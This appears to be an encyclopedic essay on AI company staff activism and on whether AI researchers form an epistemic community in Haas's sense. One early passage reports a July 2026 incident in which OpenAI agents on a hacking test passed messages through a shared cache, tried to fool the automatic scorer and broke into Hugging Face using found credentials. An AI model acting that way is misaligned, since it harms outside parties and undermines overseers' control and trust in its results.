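# AI company employees as governance actors: staff activism and epistemic communities

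## Who the employees are and how they press their employers

Researchers, engineers and other staff at AI companies have tried since at least 2018 to change what their employers build and whom they sell it to. They have written open letters, refused work, organised unions, resigned publicly and testified before lawmakers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated AI researchers and engineers as a political actor with interests distinct from those of management and governments.

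These employees work mostly at frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's London-based AI laboratory), Meta and a handful of others. Research scientists there devise and study new models, and engineers build and run them. Safety teams test whether a model can do dangerous things or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Policy teams write company rules and deal with governments. Scholars define the group differently. Belfield's "AI community" includes university faculty, graduate students and campaigners as well as company staff. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, counts only researchers and engineers in corporate and academic laboratories, and leaves out the data labellers and content moderators whose work the models also need.

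Employees of frontier AI companies are a small group. In 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 signers of one joint statement made up 8 to 10 per cent of them (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). If she was right, there are roughly 14,000 to 17,000 in total.

### Why staff learn of dangers first

A danger usually shows up first in models and test runs that nobody outside the company can see. The clearest case is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The incident set off much of the activism that followed. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

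OpenAI let three outside investigators from the nonprofit evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but all could fetch software from one shared store. Agents with impossible tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages by creating folders in that store's cache.

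By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. They also wrongly assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so they began working together to find ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search and started on 11 July. About 700 agents took part, and their written reasoning suggests that most wanted to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that one agent had found login credentials for Hugging Face and later designed a malicious upload that made its server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using the same trick.

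The three investigators had real access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI set the dates and the questions and could redact anything not yet public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They did not assess how good OpenAI's safeguards were, and they did not cover the earlier episodes. By OpenAI's account, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the break-in.

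Staff do not see everything. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. When the company found out, employees held the evidence, and outsiders reached it through them. METR's technical contact was an OpenAI safety researcher, Tomek Korbak. OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Wang and Balesni, that October. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They were defending their own role, and the July events support the slightly weaker claim that safety staff are the first people in a position to look. Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, also linked the incident to the staff. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, he cited models that had escaped their training environments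 as a reason to back a letter by frontier company employees.

### What ties them to the employer

Acting on this knowledge can cost an employee a great deal. Belfield cites a New York Times report from 2018 that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and top names millions. Stock makes the tie tighter than salary alone would, because an employee who slows a product or damages the company's name also lowers the value of their own holdings. (Money works in the other direction too. Belfield notes that many well-paid staff can afford some time without a job.)

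Technology companies also widely use non-disclosure agreements, which in Belfield's account restrict what people can say even after they leave. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, talked to the BBC despite restrictions in her contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. She said that colleagues were scared of retaliation and felt watched. Google responded that it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation.

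### The forms of employee activism

Belfield defines activism broadly, as "social and political campaigning, organising and advocacy". This includes boycotts and strikes as well as quiet work, such as talking privately with decision-makers or drafting technical standards. Its targets can be employers, governments or other members of the field. In April 2018, for instance, 50 researchers vowed to boycott the Korean university KAIST over its links with an arms company, and KAIST soon stated that it would not work on autonomous weapons. Within this, employee activism is organised or public effort by company staff to change what their employer, their field or a government does about AI. It takes these main forms.

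- Internal objection. Before OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Mikita Balesni had argued inside the company against possible new model designs that would be harder to understand or control, they told the reporters behind Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.
- Open letter. In February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI declared solidarity with Anthropic, a competitor, over its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous warfare, according to Awesome Capital's *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).
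- Refusal of work. The day after Google announced a classified Pentagon contract in April 2026, Liguori began what she called a personal sick-out, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* has her account.
- Union. DeepMind's UK staff voted by 98 per cent in May 2026 to join the Communication Workers Union and Unite, as Stan (2026) reported.
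- Resignation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a thread on X that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". It drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.
- Disclosure. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had left DeepMind the month before, wrote in July 2026 that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the Pentagon deal that it then signed. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* quotes his post.
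- Court brief. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, to oppose its plan to end the controlling role of its nonprofit parent.
- Testimony. Coxon, Turner and a former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, warned the New York City Council about the industry's course in October 2026, as described in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026).

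Everyone in the last three examples had already left their company. Current employees testified under oath at the New York hearing, but as representatives chosen by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The council's speaker complained that none of the four could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

One employee often tries several forms of pressure in turn. Liguori joined a union drive at DeepMind, helped organise a demonstration outside its office in February 2026, staged her sick-out in April and resigned in October. By then she thought petitions were too weak and said staff should have gone on strike.

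### Three kinds of demand

Press coverage tends to treat all of this as one "tech worker revolt", but the people involved want different things.

Some demands concern working conditions. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a petition by more than 1,600 Meta workers against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. Meta later let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. More than 600 laid-off Oracle employees asked for better severance pay, and Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters. AI caused both grievances, but neither group asked for changes to how AI affects the rest of the world.

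Other employees object to how customers use AI, even when the model works as designed. Google staff, for example, opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (Andrias) describes an April 2026 letter in which more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified work.

Other demands concern the safety of the systems themselves, because employees worry that developers may fail to control what they build, whoever the customer is. Coxon resigned over this worry. It was also behind Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees, by Fortune's (2026) count, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary.

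The demands get confused partly because employees can pursue one through another. DeepMind's union drive is about how the company's technology is used. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the organisers want a contractual right to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. But when Google turned the unions down in May, it described their request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). A union recognised on those terms would still have to get military contracts onto the agenda.

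Concerns about how AI is used and about its safety also overlap in substance. Andreas Kirsch, who left DeepMind in October 2026, said that current models are "not robust enough" for classified military work and that Google could not properly oversee them there. He was citing a technical weakness as a reason not to serve a particular customer. Turner resigned over the Pentagon contract, then used his time before the New York council to discuss misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Liguori considers misaligned AI a distraction and thinks talk of rogue models lets company leaders escape blame for decisions they are making now.

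The balance between these demands has shifted over time. Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher whom Bansal interviewed, says a first wave of organising ran from about 2014 to 2019, when tech workers mostly protested about outside matters such as government contracts and immigration policy. Employers ignored them or retaliated, and from 2019 to 2022 workers turned to their own working conditions and to unions. Reis, writing in 2025, still saw signs that resistance among AI researchers and engineers had lessened. It grew again the following year, when workers made all three kinds of demand at once and, after years of layoffs, felt much less secure.

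### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

The entries for 2018 follow Belfield, and those for 2019 and 2021 follow Andrias.

- March 2018: Google's part in Project Maven becomes public.
- April 2018: About 3,000 Google employees sign a letter against it.
- June 2018: Google says that it will not renew the Maven contract and publishes its AI Principles.
- August 2018: News emerges of Project Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China, and staff oppose it in another letter.
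- November 2018: Some 20,000 Google employees and contractors walk out over sexual harassment.
- 2019: Google contractors in Pittsburgh vote to unionise.
- 2021: The Alphabet Workers Union launches at Google's parent company.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google and warns of AI's dangers.
- November 2023: More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threaten to quit unless the board that dismissed chief executive Sam Altman resigns.
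- April 2024: Google dismisses employees who protested against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, leave the company.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former staff, most of them from OpenAI, publish "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".
- April 2025: Twelve former OpenAI employees submit their brief in Musk's lawsuit.
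- February 2026: Google and OpenAI staff back Anthropic's limits on military use.
- April 2026: More than 600 Google employees ask the company to refuse classified work, and Google signs a classified Pentagon contract.
- 5 May 2026: DeepMind's UK staff ask Google to recognise two unions.
- 20 May 2026: Google declines, but agrees to talks through a public mediation body.
- June 2026: Turner resigns from DeepMind.
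- 11 July 2026: OpenAI's agents begin their attack on Hugging Face.
- 28 July 2026: Employees of frontier companies publish Pacing the Frontier.
- 26 August 2026: METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation of the attack.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- 5 October 2026: Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo testify in New York.
- Early October 2026: OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It says that they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.
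- October 2026: Kirsch and Liguori resign from DeepMind over its military work.
- 12 November 2026: The two unions ask the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body for disputes over union recognition, to clear the way for a ballot at DeepMind. About 1,000 staff would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

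## What an epistemic community is and how experts influence policy

Governments often have to decide on matters their officials do not understand well, such as what a chemical does to the upper atmosphere or how a rival will react to a new weapon. In political science, an "epistemic community" is a network of experts who explain such a problem to decision makers and work for a policy that follows from the explanation. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gives the standard definition, "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge of that domain carries authority in policymaking.

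Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces the term "epistemic community" to the sociologist Burkart Holzner, who used it in 1968. Ernst Haas then brought the idea into the study of international relations, and his son Peter made it concrete enough for researchers to look for in real groups.

### The four tests

Haas defines an epistemic community by four things its members share. One of his cases, the campaign to protect the ozone layer, illustrates each of them.

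- Principled beliefs are value-based reasons for acting on a problem. In the ozone case, members believed that people should not destroy a part of the atmosphere that protects life.
- Causal beliefs concern what produces the problem and what would reduce it. Members believed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, break down ozone, so that making less of them would slow the loss.
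- Notions of validity are the standards that members themselves set for weighing evidence. Atmospheric scientists judge a claim by measurements, models and the criticism of colleagues.
- A policy project is the practical change that members work for together, because they think it will make people better off. Here it was a set of limits on CFCs.

The experts can come from any profession whose knowledge society values, including economics and engineering as well as the natural sciences. Haas does not require their knowledge to be true, so an epistemic community can be influential and wrong. He thinks nobody can compare a theory directly with reality, so agreement among informed people is the best guide available, and it can improve over time.

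Epistemic communities are usually small. To identify their members, Haas suggests reading publications, speeches and testimony to legislatures, and looking for names that recur on delegate lists for international meetings. In fields that rely on mathematical models, a researcher can compare the equations, because people whose models contain the same key variables and relationships probably hold the same causal beliefs.

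### How advice turns into policy

Haas's mechanism starts with uncertainty. Officials may know the facts of their situation but lack the general knowledge to predict what each course of action would do. Haas cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who argued that decision makers can at best list the possible outcomes, without knowing how likely each one is. They need a description of the physical or social process at work and where it is likely to lead.

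Habit can keep officials from noticing how little they know, so they often ask experts for advice only after a crisis. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming finding. Uncertainty also weakens the political calculations and procedures that normally settle policy. A leader who cannot tell how an issue will develop does not know which position would be politically useful or who would be an ally, and the usual procedures may stop working.

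Some officials turn to experts to understand a problem. Others have already chosen a policy and want someone to justify it, or someone to blame if it fails. Haas argues that experts can gain influence even in these cases because, once involved, they may steer policy towards goals the officials never had in mind.

The experts then interpret the problem by explaining what causes it, how it connects with other problems, what each option would probably do, and who would win or lose. Their account may change officials' views of what is in their country's interest. This part of the theory departs from many conventional accounts of international relations, which assume that a state's interests are clear from the start. Officials still make the decision, but experts narrow their options by arguing that some cannot work.

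In the last step, which Haas calls institutionalisation, members of the community take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies, advisory bodies and the secretariats of international organisations. Their account of the problem becomes part of how these bodies work, and it can outlast both the crisis and the balance of power that first favoured it. It also spreads between countries as experts meet at conferences and do research together, and as governments persuade one another. Haas expects a community with members in several countries to have a stronger and longer-lasting influence than a purely national one.

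Haas links the demand for experts partly to the growth of the state. Around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with 850 ministries between them, and by 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500. The US government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. These figures show that more experts worked in government, but not that they had more influence. He also reports that studies of American science policy had found that experts had, at best, slight and passing effects.

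He identifies other limits too. John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the post-war monetary system, in the same special issue, found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights. Expert consensus also does not always favour cooperation. In negotiations over international commodity agreements, experts found no joint gains from a deal, and the talks collapsed.

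### American strategists and the 1972 missile treaty

*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty back to a group of American experts. In the 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles to two sites each, which kept both countries open to attack. Adler explains this agreement by a theory that civilian strategists had worked out more than a decade earlier.

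No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders faced great uncertainty and depended on abstract models instead of experience. The people who built these models came from two main groups. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, economists and mathematicians studied nuclear strategy with quantitative methods. Albert Wohlstetter's reports on how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles made their vulnerability RAND's main concern. The economist Thomas Schelling used game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. The second group was physicists, many of whom had worked in wartime weapons laboratories. One scientific adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had directed the staff of the Gaither study, a 1957 government review of American defences. He came away convinced that nobody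 could protect the population in a global nuclear war.

Their causal theory was roughly that neither side gains by attacking first if each can still strike back after a surprise attack. If one side's missiles are vulnerable, it may fire them early in a crisis for fear of losing them. Defending cities can do similar harm, because it threatens to make the other side's retaliation useless. The other side then builds more missiles to get through, and both spend more without becoming safer. They concluded that each side should protect its weapons and leave its cities undefended. According to a historian whom Adler cites, most senior American officers found this reasoning "odd".

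The strategists also shared a principled belief that the purpose of nuclear weapons was to prevent war rather than win it. This belief separated them from both a rival school that considered nuclear wars winnable and the peace movement, which wanted to abolish the weapons. Adler nevertheless describes the community as a collection of factions with enough common ground to oppose the same rivals.

They worked out most of the theory between 1958 and 1960, then quickly reached out to a wider elite. The journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control in the autumn of 1960. An enlarged edition of 20,000 copies followed early the next year and sold out. Members were also gaining official positions. Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. From 1958 the president's science adviser also belonged to the senior group that coordinated arms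 control policy across the government. By the mid-1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was describing the arms race in the strategists' terms, as an "action-reaction phenomenon".

Pressure for an American anti-missile system grew after the Soviet Union paraded what looked like one in November 1964. The government planned a light defence called Sentinel, then replaced it with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to defend missile silos. Scientists argued against both in articles, books and testimony to Congress. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported the idea, complained that about 90 per cent of the scientists who normally spoke in public or advised part-time on defence opposed missile defence. Although the government went ahead with Safeguard, the political scientist Michael Brenner credited the scientists' testimony with separating the questions that science could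 answer from those that called for judgement. He thought this discredited the simple argument that more arms meant more security.

The ideas reached Moscow through personal contact. American and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences, an international series on science and world affairs. In early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper there on missile defence and the arms race. A joint study group on disarmament started in 1965 and met for ten years. In the early 1960s, RAND analysts had seen no interest in technical arms control among Soviet military planners, but the American scholar James Dougherty noticed a change after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

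Adler concludes that the US government chose the strategists' theory as its basis for negotiating, and that the treaty developed from this choice. He also lists other reasons why Soviet leaders signed. They saw that the Americans were ahead in technology and were about to put several separately aimed warheads on one missile, and they wanted an agreement that secured their equality with the United States. His argument is therefore stronger on why Washington wanted to limit missile defences than on why Moscow agreed. The case also suggests that experts can persuade policymakers without proof since, as Cross points out, nobody could test the strategists' theory of nuclear war, but policymakers treated it as proven.

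### Company scientists and the ozone layer

Atmospheric scientists could check their claims against measurements. Haas argues that in the ozone case they framed the issue at the start of the international debate and then proposed specific controls for governments to adopt, which pushed other options aside. He reports that scientists at a company that stood to lose from the controls stuck to their findings, even though these went against the company's immediate economic needs. He uses this example to rebut the idea that whoever pays the experts always shapes their advice. One company is enough to refute "always", but it doesn't show how often experts resist their employers' interests.

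### Interest groups, professions and movements

Most groups that try to influence policy use expert knowledge at some point. Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from the others by the beliefs their members share. The table applies his scheme to the four tests. Haas does not include advocacy coalitions, so that row follows Paul Sabatier, the political scientist who developed the idea. For Sabatier, an advocacy coalition is an alliance of officials, lobbyists, researchers and journalists who share basic values and assumptions about a problem and act together over many years.

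| Group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Notions of validity | Policy project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Interest group | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Social movement | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Profession | Not shared | Shared | Shared | Not shared |
| Advocacy coalition | Shared | Broadly shared | Not required | Shared |

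An epistemic community differs from an interest group in how it responds to contrary evidence. Haas claims that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on and look for other arguments. His example is whaling, where three groups tried to influence the same international rules. Cetologists, who study whales, formed an epistemic community. The managers of the whaling industry were an interest group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition built around the issue.

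A profession is too broad to be an epistemic community. Economists share methods and standards but disagree about what governments should do. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, who favour government spending to counter recessions, can form an epistemic community because its members also share values and a policy programme.

Social movements start from a moral conviction. Cross's example is a gathering of "Free Tibet" activists, who may consult experts on human rights law but do not derive their aim from professional knowledge. She thinks the source of a group's goals affects its influence as well as how it is classified, since experts lose authority with officials once their policy goals seem to come from anything other than their expertise.

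### When experts persuade

After 1992, scholars mostly asked when epistemic communities succeed. Anthony Zito brought their answers together in a review, and Cross later condensed them into a table of conditions under five headings.

- Scope conditions: the issue is new, complex or politically prominent and leaves decision makers uncertain, or they are unhappy with past policy.
- Political opportunity: the experts can reach all the top decision makers they need, and they anticipate what other actors will want and do.
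- Phase in the policy process: they try to influence the terms of the early debate instead of the final decision, and they work on technical questions instead of broad political beliefs.
- Coalition building: their rivals are less united or less sure of their aims, and the experts themselves share high professional status and norms.
- Policy field coherence: respected numerical data exist, the issue concerns natural more than social systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.

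Zito concluded from his study of European acid rain policy that experts in the European Union have most influence early in the policy process, when nobody yet knows what change will cost, existing policy is unclear and a crisis has unsettled decision makers. Later in the process, people can block an idea at many points.

Cross then revises the concept and disagrees with parts of this list. She rejects the heavy emphasis on crises. She argues that uncertainty is normal in international affairs, and that a crisis may lead officials to consult experts but does not make them follow the advice. Experts can also change policy gradually, through everyday persuasion. Those who do well in a crisis have often persuaded officials to listen to them beforehand.

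She also disputes the preference for natural science and numbers. In her view, diplomats, judges, generals and clergy can all form epistemic communities, because the criterion is whether society recognises their expertise. One of her examples is Nukhet Sandal's study of Protestant leaders in South Africa. These leaders shared rigorous training in interpreting religious texts, and Sandal credits them with helping to end apartheid.

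Cross's main hypothesis is that an epistemic community has more influence when it is more united. She treats these communities as stronger or weaker, whereas earlier writers had treated them as either existing or not. She measures cohesion by how selective and demanding the members' training is, the frequency and quality of their meetings, whether they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. Informal meetings in small groups help most. Members do not have to be strong on every measure, and people who disagree on substance may still reach a common position if they trust one another's professional conduct.

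Cross also includes experts who work inside the institutions they influence. She quotes William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, who studied trade negotiators: "the issue is not where community members sit but instead what they say." Her best evidence is the ambassadors whom member states send to the European Union. Their governments give them instructions and can punish them for deviating. But according to Cross, their common culture is strong enough that they avoid hard bargaining and try to persuade their governments to accept a joint position. When senior military representatives have orders that would break an existing consensus, they sometimes stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read the orders out.

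These examples suggest that an employer's instructions do not always determine what its experts do. But some of the evidence is self-reported. When Cross interviewed the military representatives in 2009, they said that they reached consensus easily, which people in their position have reason to say. She presents the link between cohesion and influence as something for future studies to test.

### Objections to the concept

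Much of the evidence comes from cases in which the experts won, and Zito admitted that he had deliberately chosen an easy test. The political scientists David Toke and Ronald Krebs complained that relying on such cases makes it easy to overstate experts' influence. A researcher who starts from a treaty and works back will usually find some experts who had recommended it, but there were also experts whose proposals failed and whom nobody studied.

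Haas had foreseen part of the problem and asked researchers to compare countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, to look at policy before and after its involvement, and to consider what would have happened without it. Few did, and twenty years later Cross found that most of the research still consisted of single cases. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* examines disappointing results in US-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. Many of the programmes faltered even though scientists and strategists of the kind Adler had described supported them. People usually blame high-level politics and changing national interests, and if they are right, a well-connected expert network could not overcome these obstacles.

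Krebs argued that leaders may accept expert guidance on the effects of a pollutant, but seldom on the basic issues of foreign policy. Cross replied that governments and experts often work together on both kinds of issue, and that many experts already sit inside government. This answers the concern about experts' access to government, but it does not show that leaders defer to them when the stakes are high.

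The theory also depends heavily on agreement among experts. Haas accepts that politics tends to decide the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps. Rival communities can form within one field, as Jeremy Youde found in the dispute over the causes of AIDS in South Africa. It is unclear how much agreement a community needs. Adler's strategists succeeded as a loose alliance of factions, while Cross expects tightly knit communities to do best. Experts can also agree and still be wrong. Haas cites Stephen Van Evera's work on the years before 1914, when a widely shared faith in attacking first helped cause the First World War.

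Claire Dunlop objected that Haas never made clear which of his four tests matters most in explaining what members want. His text supports her objection. In his diagram, members of a profession share causal beliefs but lack a common policy project. In his closing pages, he writes that any knowledge-based group may have a policy project, and that shared values and causal beliefs distinguish an epistemic community. Two researchers who follow Haas could therefore classify the same group differently.

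Other critics accept that experts have influence but object to it, because the public loses some of its access to power if elected politicians hand decisions to specialists. Haas reports this worry but answers it only in part, by arguing that specialists are less uniformly biased than the critics suppose.

The hardest problem is telling whether experts are acting on their knowledge or their interests. Krebs asked how anyone could know that experts were not just pursuing their careers or their country's advantage. James Sebenius and Dunlop added that experts have to join political coalitions to get anything done, and then end up bargaining like everyone else. The American physicists who campaigned against missile defence were doing politics as well as giving advice.

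Haas concedes that funding, career prospects and social background influence which questions scientists study and how they see the answers, but he argues that these influences vary among experts and can be undone. He says shared values and causal beliefs can outweigh the pressure to tell superiors what they want to hear. His examples include the company scientists in the ozone case and C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion but, as US surgeon general, resisted political pressure to condemn abortion on medical grounds.

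In both examples, people's evidence conflicted with what their employer wanted or with their own convictions. An outsider can see whether an expert follows the evidence only when there is such a conflict. When knowledge and interest agree, Haas's claim that true members would withdraw if their causal beliefs proved wrong is very hard to check, because the occasion may never arise. Cross recommends long interviews with members and the people who deal with them, and a close reading of a network's founding documents. These methods can reveal what members say their motives are, and sometimes show that they contradict themselves.

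In 2020 Belfield applied Haas's definition and the conditions in Cross's table to AI researchers, nearly all of whom work for a company or a university.

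## Whether AI company researchers form an epistemic community

Belfield thought AI company researchers formed an epistemic community. In one paragraph he credited the AI community with recognised expertise, common policy projects and a "strong set of shared causal beliefs and notions of validity". He did not say what those beliefs were, but he was more specific about the projects, which included getting companies to take ethics and safety seriously and opposing particular decisions by management.

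He gave more space to Cross's conditions for success and found that all five roughly held. The effects of AI on society were new, complicated and politically prominent. Researchers could reach executives and senior politicians, and in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons they had anticipated what the national delegations would want. There were respected statistics on how often machine-learning systems made mistakes or treated groups unequally, though nobody had data on the humanitarian effects of weapons that no army had yet deployed. Researchers had also started early, with open letters in 2015 that influenced how companies and governments later framed the subject. They seemed more united than the people who wanted to treat military AI as ordinary business.

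Belfield was least sure that this unity would last. Members of the field had gone to the same few conferences for years and posted their papers and code on the same free sites. A much larger intake might be less close-knit, although university courses in AI ethics could help. He also thought supporters of military work might turn out to be the more cohesive network.

His evidence came mostly from public campaigns, along with anonymous interviews with activists and diplomats. Thousands of people had signed in these campaigns, including 4,500 AI and robotics researchers who signed the letter against autonomous weapons. But signatures don't show how many people disagree with a letter, and he cited no survey of what researchers believed. More evidence is now available, most importantly a statement that employees of competing companies signed in 2026.

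### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signers say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of designing and training their successors. They argue that nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but there is "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it, and the means to slow down together do not exist. The signers therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

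The signers do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also do not name a limit on AI systems, a warning sign that should trigger a slowdown, or a body that would decide. Some reporters missed this. Gold wrote for CNN, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

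Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Early signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, when it had 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from other firms such as Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Mistral. Nearly a quarter of all signers were anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*, and it later rose to 1,386.

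Andrew Trask, founder of the nonprofit OpenMined, compared the signatures with the number of people listing each company as their employer on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints Trask's figures for the evening of 28 July.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
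| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so the headcounts probably include some contractors and some former staff with outdated profiles, and leave out employees who have no profile. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for company names, so anyone who wrote "Google DeepMind, Google" would be counted twice. The Google row is even less reliable because its headcount seems to be DeepMind's alone, but its signers include people in Google Cloud and other parts of the company. DeepMind's own share is therefore probably below 1.9 per cent. Jasmine Wang's guess that signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier staff does not fit these headcounts. Even all 1,386 signers would be only about 5 per cent of Trask's total, which leaves out Meta.

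Both numbers in the fraction include people who are not researchers. The signers include recruiters, account executives, a content producer and one of OpenAI's lawyers, and the LinkedIn figure covers everyone from scientists to sales staff. Nobody has published the share of research staff who signed. thezvi thinks that far more than 4 per cent of the best-known people did, which seems right judging by the names at the top of the list. Even a low share would not rule out an epistemic community, since such communities are usually small.

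Self-selection is harder to allow for. Employees could record agreement by signing but had no way to record disagreement. Those who did not sign may have objected to the text, never seen it, worried about their manager's reaction or disliked petitions. Anthropic's chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the request, whereas Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond to CNN. Part of the gap between 9.8 and 1.9 per cent may therefore reflect how safe or welcome signing felt.

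### Shared values

The test for principled beliefs is the easiest of Haas's four tests to pass. In the 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied, signers repeatedly say that people should keep control of AI and that companies should not gamble with everyone's future. Several add that the decision belongs to the public. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes to decide the pace of progress, and Toby Scales of Google Cloud does not want capital markets alone to shape AI.

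But few people anywhere would reject these values, and the signers weigh them differently. The statement presents extra time as a way "to realize AI's potential". Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed but thinks preventing mass death is a more pressing reason (thezvi, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy hopes for a galaxy full of coexisting superintelligences and promises to fight any permanent pause. Dylan Moore, also at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead. The ozone scientists' principle was just as general, but it was enough because they could agree on CFC limits without first ranking it against other goods. AI researchers pass the test at the same level of generality, but pacing would soon force them to choose between values they rank differently.

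### Shared beliefs about causes

The signers argue that AI will soon do much of AI research, that progress may then become too fast for humans to control, that competition stops anyone from slowing down alone, and that a coordinated slowdown would help.

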